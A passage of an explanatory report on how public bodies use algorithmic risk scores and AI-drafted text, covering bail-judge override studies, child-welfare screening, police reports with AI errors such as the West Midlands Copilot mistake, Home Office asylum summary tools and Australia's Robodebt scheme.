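Kentucky's rules make it possible to test this. From 2011 to 2013, a defendant with 13 points counted as moderate risk and one with 14 counted as high risk, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. The two defendants would have been much alike, but the recommendation of release without money bail applied only to the one with 13 points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares cases in which judges received recommendations with cases in which they did not. It finds that lenient recommendations increased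 lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The recommendation therefore had an effect separate from the information in the score. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes the consequences of a mistake less serious for the judge.

Elections seem to make judges less likely to override an algorithm's advice to detain. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow this advice for high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the number of released defendants who missed court or were arrested changed little.

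*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they cited scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. If judges elsewhere do the same, a reference to the score in a judge's written reasons is weak evidence that the score affected the outcome.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can separate a score's effect from other influences on a judge. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, the tool New Jersey also uses. In each case the judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets defendants go home without depositing money. The tool came with a recommendation for one or the other.

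Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge could not see it, and in 75.5% when the judge could. Most of the agreement in the second group would have happened anyway, so the 75.5% figure overstates how often the judge was following the tool.

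The score did not make decisions measurably more accurate. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without it, and made mistakes about as often. Seeing the recommendation did not clearly help the judge override it in the right cases, either. Kosuke Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect in an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020).

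Always following the tool's recommendations would have been worse, because they were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. The judge saw 335 recommendations for cash bail and rejected 162 of them. So the judge did prevent some of the tool's mistakes in Dane County, but would probably have avoided them just as well without the tool.

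Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it too was harsher than the judge. Much stronger models have since replaced it, so that result is weak evidence of what current AI could do.

### Are the overrides right?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the largest study of this question. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a big mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 2024).

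A judge who overrides the tool may be more lenient than its designers, which is not a mistake. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested. Following the tool would have meant releasing the 80 with the lowest scores. If only 14 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's choices were worse than the tool's.

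The judge will have detained some of the 80 people the tool would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if free. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and the more lenient judges had released similar people. Angelova and colleagues used those people's outcomes to estimate how the detained people would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, while about 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. The researchers report the same split in the journal version, published in 2025.

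The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. The two groups differed in how they used facts the tool left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to serious aggravating factors. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a violent crime. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges, the weaker ones said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better ones mentioned mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

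These results are compatible with the Wisconsin trial, where the judge did better than the tool. That trial used the tool's own cut-off for cash bail, which was harsh and produced many false positives. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the cut-off and compared only how well judges and the tool ranked defendants by risk. A tool can rank people fairly well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The two studies also involved different tools and courts.

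The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had little chance to find a mistake like the one in Daniel's record. They usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. The hearing typically lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Their poor results may be due as much to this procedure as to human judgement. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of accuracy because they depend partly on where the police patrol. A judge who allows for heavy policing in a defendant's neighbourhood could look less accurate than she is. However, the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

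### Staff who resisted wrong scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a risk score to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff had done. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

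This study is the clearest field evidence that officials can correct mistaken scores. Nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against their own information. A bail judge often has little beyond the report that contains the score. The study found only that staff were less likely to follow wrong scores, so some of those scores probably still affected decisions.

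Lee and colleagues tested whether experts pass on errors that come from how a model was built, in an experiment at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions cycle. They built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models disagreed on 73% of the applicants.

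Applicants were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in when officers saw the higher of their two scores, a difference that could be due to chance. But only about 4% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, so the experiment could have missed an effect that mattered to them. The officers also did not know that a second model existed or how uncertain the scores were, so the experiment did not test whether a warning about uncertainty helps. Their decisions barely depended on which score they saw, but they may have either used the scores sensibly or mostly ignored them.

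### Overrides and race

Discretion can widen racial gaps as well as reduce them. Albright found that judges in Kentucky departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide effect on racial gaps, but the gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. One reason was that judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than Black defendants with the same scores.

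Removing the judge would not solve the problem if the tool is also biased. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) found that a different Virginia tool, used before trial, misclassified Black defendants more often than white ones, and that judicial officers did so to an even greater extent. People also disagree about what counts as a fair score, most famously in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial American tool.

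Evidence from the Allegheny County hotline points in the other direction. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with decisions based on the score alone. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, using the score alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, and the staff reduced it to 9%.

The county dismissed the finding as hypothetical because its tool never decides alone. That is a fair objection to treating the 20% figure as the tool's actual effect on families, but it is weaker against the claim about staff, because measuring what their overrides changed requires estimating what would have happened without them. The study was not designed to test whether introducing the tool widened the gap, which would require comparing staff who had the score with staff who did not.

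A smaller gap also doesn't show that staff made fewer mistakes. If neighbours and teachers report Black families too readily, staff who screen out more of those reports may be correcting an error in the score. They could also be missing children in danger. The fall from 20% to 9% fits either explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a more direct test because they could identify which scores were wrong.

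### What an override rate shows

Some European authorities have recorded very low override rates. Poland introduced software in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation. The clerks lacked time and worried about how their managers would react. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

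Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the danger that a victim of domestic violence faces from her partner or former partner. A 2022 audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's risk level in about 95% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi to score prisoners' risk of reoffending or violence. Figures from the Catalan justice department, published by the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2021, showed that staff disagreed with its scores 3.2% of the time.

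| Place and use | Output | How often officials departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, help for jobseekers | Group assigned | 0.58% |
| Catalonia, prisons | Risk score | 3.2% |
| Spain, domestic violence | Risk level | About 5% |
| Mid-Atlantic US city, bail | Release or detain | 18% |
| Dane County, Wisconsin, bail | Signature bond or cash bail | 24.5% |
| Virginia, sentencing | Diversion of low-risk offenders | About 60% (median judge) |
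| Kentucky, bail | Release without money bail | About two thirds (median judge) |

The rates are not strictly comparable, partly because the Virginia and Kentucky figures cover only lenient advice, while the others cover all the advice officials received. But the differences are too large to come from the counting method alone. Judges have secure authority and a tradition of independence, which clerks in Polish job centres lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance on risk scores in courts. That conclusion may not hold for benefit offices or prisons.

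A low override rate alone is not enough to tell whether staff are passive. For example, two offices might each receive 1,000 scores and override 20 of them. In the first office, the tool is wrong 25 times. Staff correct 19 of those scores and wrongly change one that was right, which leaves 7 mistakes. In the second, the tool is wrong 200 times. Staff correct 4 of those scores and wrongly change 16 that were right, which leaves 212 mistakes. Both offices override 2% of scores, but the first has excellent reviewers, while the second would have made fewer mistakes by leaving every score alone. Staff in the second office did no better than chance, because one in five of the scores they changed had been wrong, the same share as among all the scores.

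Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool or the reviewer's skill. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out the rule that homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis, Missouri, usually seemed to follow, then looked at the exceptions. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of scarce housing when places had just become free. Exceptions were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, perhaps because of staffing and intake schedules. These caseworkers had no AI tool to override, but the same pressures would affect caseworkers who had one.

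To interpret an override rate, an authority needs to know how many scores were wrong and whether staff changed them. It can estimate both by having someone re-examine a random sample of cases, including those where staff agreed with the tool.

Checking cases one at a time will miss some errors, just as Daniel's judge could not have seen that a tool generally rated young men's risk too high. Oxford researchers originally used data on Swedish prisoners to build OxRec, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Dutch probation service has used it, and the Dutch justice inspectorate found errors in it. A fault in a formula can make thousands of scores slightly too low while each one looks plausible to the probation officer who reads it.

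### Does human oversight legitimise flawed tools?

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the pretrial experiments, examined 41 policies from around the world that require human oversight of algorithms. In a 2022 article, he argues that these policies depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, which research suggests people mostly can't do. He concludes that the policies give little protection and, worse, make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool, because it can point to the human who has the final say. If the tool causes harm, the blame tends to fall on the official who failed to catch the mistake rather than on the managers who bought the tool or the company that built it.

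*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws on Green's argument that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". It also cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them improved performance when the human was better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better. If this holds for public decisions, human review could do less to improve accuracy as the tools get better.

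The main reply is that officials know things the tool does not. The hotline staff in Allegheny County did, and so did the best tenth of the bail judges. Lee and colleagues describe a trial at Georgia State University in which about two thirds of advisers' interventions with students seemed to draw on information the algorithm lacked. Managers can have this kind of knowledge too. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency case lists drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. Using the algorithm instead of the managers cut the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The algorithm assigned work rather than scoring risk, but the result shows that removing discretion can harm an organisation's performance.

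Discretion also has purposes other than accuracy. A judge who is lenient towards a teenager with a high risk score is applying a principle about blame, which would still be relevant however accurate the scores became. English law on fettering discretion likewise requires officials to stay willing to consider exceptions, whether or not the exceptions they make are usually right.

These replies show that people can add something valuable, but not that they will do so whenever a rule requires a human, which is the assumption Green criticises. He does not conclude that machines should decide alone, but wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. The evidence supports him on this, because officials' ability to correct scores varies widely. An agency cannot rely on the hotline study if its own staff have two minutes per case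 and no information beyond the score.

Green's claim about legitimacy has less evidence behind it. The studies of judges and caseworkers measure what individuals do with scores. They do not test whether governments buy worse tools because a human will have the final say, or would buy fewer without that reassurance. The temptation is easy to understand, but researchers would have to study purchasing decisions to find out how often agencies act on it.

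The court evidence is also hard to act on. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the most skilled judges should keep their discretion while courts find ways to train or constrain the rest. A benefit office could probably do something similar by sending doubtful cases to its best reviewers. This would be much harder for a court, because the law gives every judge the power to decide, including those whose overrides are no better than chance.

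## How is AI-written text checked before officials rely on it?

The official who asked for the text usually reads and signs it. This is a weak check because a false sentence written by AI reads much like a true one. To find mistakes, the official has to compare the text with the recording, transcript or document it was based on, which uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

An official who distrusts a risk score can set it aside and decide on the rest of the file, but a two-page summary may contain forty separate statements, and the official has to work out which of them to distrust. If each statement independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all forty are right is about 67% (0.99^40). About one summary in three would then contain a mistake, although a reader who checked a single statement would almost always find it correct.

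Some mistakes are inventions, called hallucinations. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can describe a plausible event that never happened. An official can catch these inventions by looking for each statement in the source.

That method does not catch omissions. If an asylum seeker says in her interview that soldiers detained her twice, and the summary mentions only one detention, every line may be true. The caseworker will find the second detention only by reading the transcript.

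*Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), a Police Professional article by the computing lecturer Simon Thorne, warns against checking AI output by asking the system how it reached its answer, because it may make up the explanation too.

### A football match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police recommended that no away supporters attend, mainly citing disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. On 16 October a safety advisory group chaired by the city council advised Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.

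After strong public criticism, the group arranged to meet again on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to set out their information and intelligence in writing. The police stated in their report that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham, a London club, on 9 November 2023. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, not Maccabi, and anyone who looked up the result could have found the mistake quickly.

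In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Sir Andy Cooke (2026), then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, gave the Home Secretary his preliminary findings on the affair. Craig Guildford, chief constable of West Midlands Police, had told Cooke's inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. He said the same to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. But another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

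Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to the committee on 12 January. He wrote that until a few days earlier he had understood that the match came from a Google search. Cooke found that officers kept poor records, which may help explain why the chief constable was wrong about the source of a sentence in his own force's report. Cooke was not investigating individual misconduct and made no finding that Guildford had lied.

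### How much did Copilot's mistake matter?

The order of events is important here, because the police gave the group information four times.

| Date in October 2025 | What the police provided | What Cooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Oral briefing | Accurate apart from one discrepancy, about burned flags |
| 10 | Letter | Inaccurate statements and an unbalanced account of Amsterdam |
| 16 | Oral briefing, at the meeting that led to the advice | Did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
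| 24 | Written report for the second meeting | Repeated the letter's inaccuracies and added more, including the West Ham match |

The group therefore received the claim about the invented match eight days after it had advised Villa to exclude the supporters. Liberty has written that the ban was based on intelligence that Copilot hallucinated, which overstates the software's role. Cooke did think the commanders had the various inaccuracies in mind when they made their recommendation, but he gave no date for the Copilot search. The sentence he quoted is also only a claim that the match took place, with no mention of trouble.

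Cooke attributed only the West Ham sentence to AI. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors they had deployed 1,200. They had mentioned 5,000 in reference to a match in Paris. The report also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river. According to the Dutch police, one person went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by others. The West Midlands officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders had disposed of his handwritten notes.

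Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, had influenced the recommendation and how strongly the police presented it. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. He found that some of the material had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report. The unit's ordinary checks might have caught both the West Ham match and the Dutch figures, even if no one knew AI was involved.

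The group would almost certainly have given the same advice without Copilot. By the second meeting, Maccabi had also announced that it would not take up any tickets, so the false match probably did not change who attended. It mainly affected trust in the police. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament on 14 January that she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired that week. Jacques (2026) reported in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* that the force had apologised and said its errors were unintentional.

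Jacques also quotes James Arrowsmith of the law firm Browne Jacobson, who points out that AI has entered many workplaces through search engines and browser add-ons that nobody formally adopted. An officer may not realise that the paragraph at the top of a results page was written by AI, and so may see no reason to check it.

### Allegations of slanted evidence in Derbyshire

The false match in the West Midlands report seems to have been unintentional. A case in Derbyshire raises a harder problem, because an officer there allegedly used AI to get the text he wanted.

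Derbyshire Constabulary announced in June 2026 that it was investigating whether an officer had perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the force had removed the officer from frontline duties and that prosecutors were contacting defence teams and courts. Irish Legal News' *England* cites unnamed sources who allege that the detective used a chatbot to write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and told it to maximise the impact of the statements and produce material likely to lead to charges. Prosecutors are reviewing a number of rape convictions.

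The Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog for England and Wales, has been investigating a senior Derbyshire detective since August 2026. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* reports allegations that the detective used Copilot to assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and entered sensitive information about cases. The force approved Copilot in May 2025 for drafting and summarising, but barred officers from entering operational or personal data. The force has not named the officer in the criminal investigation, so it is unclear whether that investigation and the watchdog's concern the same person. The watchdog has made no finding, and by late August nobody had been charged in the criminal case.

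If the allegations are true, asking the officer to read the text more carefully would not have helped, because the officer wanted the exaggeration. A statement can exaggerate a victim's distress without containing a fact that anyone could disprove, so someone else would have to compare it with a recording of what the victim said.

Shortly before the Derbyshire announcement, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, disclosed that he had told several forces to stop using AI to draft court statements. He knew of no prosecution that had collapsed because of the practice. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that forces had begun using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them. PoliceAI does not oppose the idea in principle, and Thorne reports that it is developing its own tools to prepare case files and check their quality, with pilots in 2026 and a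 national rollout planned for 2027.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

American police departments use AI to draft reports. Axon's Draft One writes a draft from a transcript of body-camera audio, leaving bracketed gaps for details that the officer must add. The officer then edits the text and signs it. A department can also have the software insert absurd sentences, which the officer must delete before submitting the report. Deleting them shows that the officer has read the draft, but not that the officer has compared it with the recording.

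In Utah, software that had picked up the sound of a Disney film drafted a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. TechSpot reports that a person caught this obvious mistake before anyone submitted the report. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, which includes Seattle, found a subtler mistake in an otherwise excellent report, which mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They told local police that, for now, they would not accept narratives written with AI.

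The best test so far of whether AI saves officers time on reports is a randomised trial that Ian Adams and colleagues published in 2024, covering 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Officers with the AI tool took about as long as those without it. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also dropped the AI tool Draft One after a three-month trial because it had not saved a significant amount of time. Both trials used early versions of the software, and newer ones may be faster. Suppliers have said that AI can cut the time officers spend on reports by 80% to 90%, a claim that the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* questions.

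There is less evidence on accuracy. Axon has reported that in its own blind comparison, reviewers rated AI-assisted reports at least as highly as those officers wrote themselves for qualities such as completeness, neutrality and coherence. But a reviewer can judge coherence without seeing the footage. Measuring accuracy would require comparing a large sample of reports with the footage and counting the false statements and omissions.

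### The vanishing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original draft, so only the edited version remained once the officer had finished. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create more disclosure work for police departments and prosecutors.

A missing draft can matter a great deal in court. Suppose a report includes the sentence "the suspect reached for his waistband". If the officer added it, it is her account of what she saw. If it was already in the draft, the software may have made it up, because an audio recording doesn't capture a silent gesture. The signed report looks the same either way, and months later the officer may not remember whether she added the sentence.

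Officers can answer questions about rough drafts they wrote themselves, even though nobody keeps those drafts, but they cannot explain why software chose a word.

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers official police reports written wholly or partly with AI. Each report must name the AI program and state that AI helped to write it. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings were used to produce the report.

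A defence lawyer who has the draft and the recording can find out where the waistband sentence came from. The notice alone would not help much, because it covers the whole report and does not mark particular sentences. SB 524 also lets departments decide how officers should review a draft, so an officer could sign after only reading it through.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

UK asylum caseworkers use two Home Office AI tools that generate text. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about conditions in a claimant's country, using the department's own policy notes. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

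The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, which ran from May to December 2024. Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, which implies roughly 49 minutes rather than 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged these times themselves.

Technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found similar quality. However, the pilot did not test whether caseworkers would notice a bad summary, because the specialists had already removed the ones they knew about.

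The summaries also gave no references to the transcript. The designers left the references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. Of the 26 people who answered the survey, 77% said a summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) covers the tools in everyday use, drawing on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses. It found that Home Office experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed.

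If those 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between about 17% and 28%. The Home Office has not published the form its checkers used, so outsiders cannot tell how serious a mistake had to be for a summary to fail. The rate may not be comparable with the pilot's 9%. It is also weak evidence about newer AI, since Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

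### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make every decision and cannot use the tools in isolation. In *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer, the minister Alex Norris adds that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026). Quality checks on decisions include whether the caseworker considered every document. Norris was asked how the department would keep inaccurate summaries from reaching caseworkers, and he did not describe any screening like the pilot's.

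If caseworkers read the whole transcript, a bad summary should do limited harm. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so the 23 minutes saved could well come from not rereading a whole file when they return to it weeks after the interview. The saving might also come from reading the transcript less closely the first time, which the rule is meant to prevent. The published figures do not separate the two.

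Claimants could catch some mistakes, since they know what they said. Illingworth notes that they may correct the interview record but cannot see the summary. The Home Office does not tell them that the summary exists.

### The legal opinion of March 2026

Open Rights Group commissioned *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint opinion by lawyers. On fairness, where their conclusion is firmest, the lawyers consider that asylum seekers have a right to know that AI is used in their claims and to see what it produced, and that failing to tell them is likely to be unlawful.

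On most other points, the lawyers describe risks. A caseworker who relies on a summary that leaves out a key fact may fail to consider relevant evidence or base the decision on a factual mistake. The lawyers argue that the *Tameside* duty of inquiry is heavier here because so much is at stake, and that the Home Office could breach it by not monitoring accuracy and bias. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights also requires a rigorous assessment of the risk that a claimant will be tortured if sent home, and the lawyers doubt that an assessment based on unchecked summaries would be rigorous enough.

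They also assessed the tools against the government's AI Playbook, a 2025 guide for departments, and found serious shortcomings. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* states that the Home Office later confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles. The Playbook is guidance, so departing from it is not automatically unlawful, but a court could take it into account.

The opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a ruling. The lawyers relied on public information and finished it before all caseworkers had the summary tool. They said they could see no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, a gap that Norris's answer partly fills. Their argument about fairness seems the hardest to answer, because requiring caseworkers to read the transcript does not help a claimant correct the summary.

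The borders inspector may examine the tools next year. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information, and that in 2025 the inspector found the effectiveness and reliability of one tool "were varied".

### Judges who signed AI-written errors

Judges, like police officers, have relied on AI-written text without checking it properly. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in an investor lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misdescribed cases. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. The judges later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern for Neals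 had used ChatGPT and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review.

AI-written text can also reach a judge through lawyers. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia appeal court set aside an order in a divorce case because it relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order and the trial judge had signed it.

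In July 2025, the US federal courts issued interim guidance that allows judges and their staff to use AI but cautions against delegating decisions to it. Judges and staff are expected to independently verify anything the AI produces. Individual courts may set their own rules.

In England and Wales, the October 2025 guidance for judges makes them personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It accepts that AI can be useful for summarising text if the judge makes sure the summary is accurate, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge cannot verify independently. Judges who follow the guidance do not generally have to disclose that they used AI. Christopher McNall, a tax tribunal judge, chose to do so in a 2025 decision on a procedural dispute. He explained that he had used Copilot to summarise the documents and had satisfied himself that the summaries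 were accurate.

### A sound check

The first step is to link every factual statement to its source, such as a line in the transcript or a time on the recording. An officer trying to source the West Ham match would have found nothing. The checker has to open each link, because an AI tool can also cite a page that does not support the statement. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

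Links do not show what the text leaves out, so the official should read the original wherever the outcome depends on it. If a caseworker is about to refuse a claim because the summary suggests that the claimant changed her story, he needs to read everything she said about those events, including the interpreter's questions. A wrong date that does not affect the outcome can wait for a routine correction. Reading the original takes time, and a tool that saves 23 minutes is of little use if checking its output properly takes 25.

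The organisation should keep the AI draft, the source material and the instructions the official typed, as well as the final version. In a case like the one alleged in Derbyshire, the instructions could be the most revealing part of the file.

Finally, the file should record who checked the text and what they compared it with. A lawyer can question the checker and test the claim if the entry reads "PC Shah compared paragraphs 3 to 9 with the footage on 4 March", but not if it reads only "Reviewed by officer".

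## What goes wrong when AI sorts cases before anyone decides them?

When AI sorts cases, officials examine the ones it flags and seldom see the ones it passes over, so they can find only some of its mistakes. Before an official decides anything, the sorting can also determine whom an office investigates, who waits and how much attention a file gets.

Public bodies often treat triage as preparation for a decision, so many of the safeguards for decisions don't apply to it. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems that only perform a "preparatory task" from its high-risk rules, but not systems that profile people.

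In October 2026 a British MP asked how many benefit claims AI had referred for investigation, how often the referrals proved right and how the results differed between groups. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She gave none of the figures requested. Yet DWP has for years used a machine learning model to flag requests for benefit advances, which staff then review. The reply is accurate only if that review does not count as an investigation, or if a referral does not count as direct when staff review the case first.

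### A tool that flags one claim in twenty

In an invented example, an office receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are wrong. Its new tool flags 5,000 claims (5%) and catches half of the wrong ones. So 1,000 of the flagged claims are wrong and 4,000 are correct. The other 1,000 wrong claims go through unflagged.

Staff who open the 5,000 flagged files will find a mistake in one out of five, compared with one in fifty if they opened files at random. But they cannot work out from this tenfold improvement, or from the success rate itself, how many mistakes the tool misses. They would find the same 1,000 mistakes whether the tool had caught every wrong claim or only a tenth of 10,000.

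To find out how many mistakes the tool misses, the office has to open some of the files it did not flag. About 1.05% of the 95,000 unflagged claims are wrong (1,000 ÷ 95,000), so a random sample of 1,000 should contain ten or eleven wrong claims. The sample could easily contain anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance, so the office would estimate between 400 and 1,600 missed mistakes. A sample of 5,000 would narrow the range to roughly 700 to 1,300, but it would double the total number of files to open. Even the smaller sample would show that the tool misses some mistakes.

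Sampling also protects against a feedback loop. Suppose the north and south of a city each submit the same number of claims, and 1,000 claims from each are wrong. The tool flags 4,000 claims in the north and 1,000 in the south, and a fifth of the flags in each half are right, so staff find 800 wrong claims in the north and 200 in the south. If the supplier retrains the tool on those results, the tool will rate northerners as much riskier, although claims from both halves are equally likely to be wrong. A random sample of unflagged claims would correct this, because the tool missed 800 wrong claims in the south and only 200 in the north.

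### Robodebt: how a warning sign became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is relevant here because officials raised debts using a signal that staff had previously used to decide where to look. The scheme was not AI in the modern sense, since its central calculation was simple division. The overview by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), sets out the steps.

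For years the benefit agency had compared the income claimants declared with the income employers reported to the tax office. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year where the mismatch was large and overpayment was very likely. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years. It expected this to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package of measures would save over five years.

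The new method relied on income averaging. By law, benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers often reported a single figure for a whole year. The system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights. For example, an invented claimant, Mia, earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the next 13, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, giving A$500 for each. She then appears to have undeclared earnings for every fortnight she was on benefit, and so to owe money.

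The agency also shifted the burden of proof by telling people to go online and explain the mismatch. If they did not, it raised a debt based on the average, potentially with a 10% penalty. Some of the periods in question were five years old, although the agency's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Letters to old addresses went unanswered, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Some of those who logged in confirmed their correct annual total without being warned that the system would average it.

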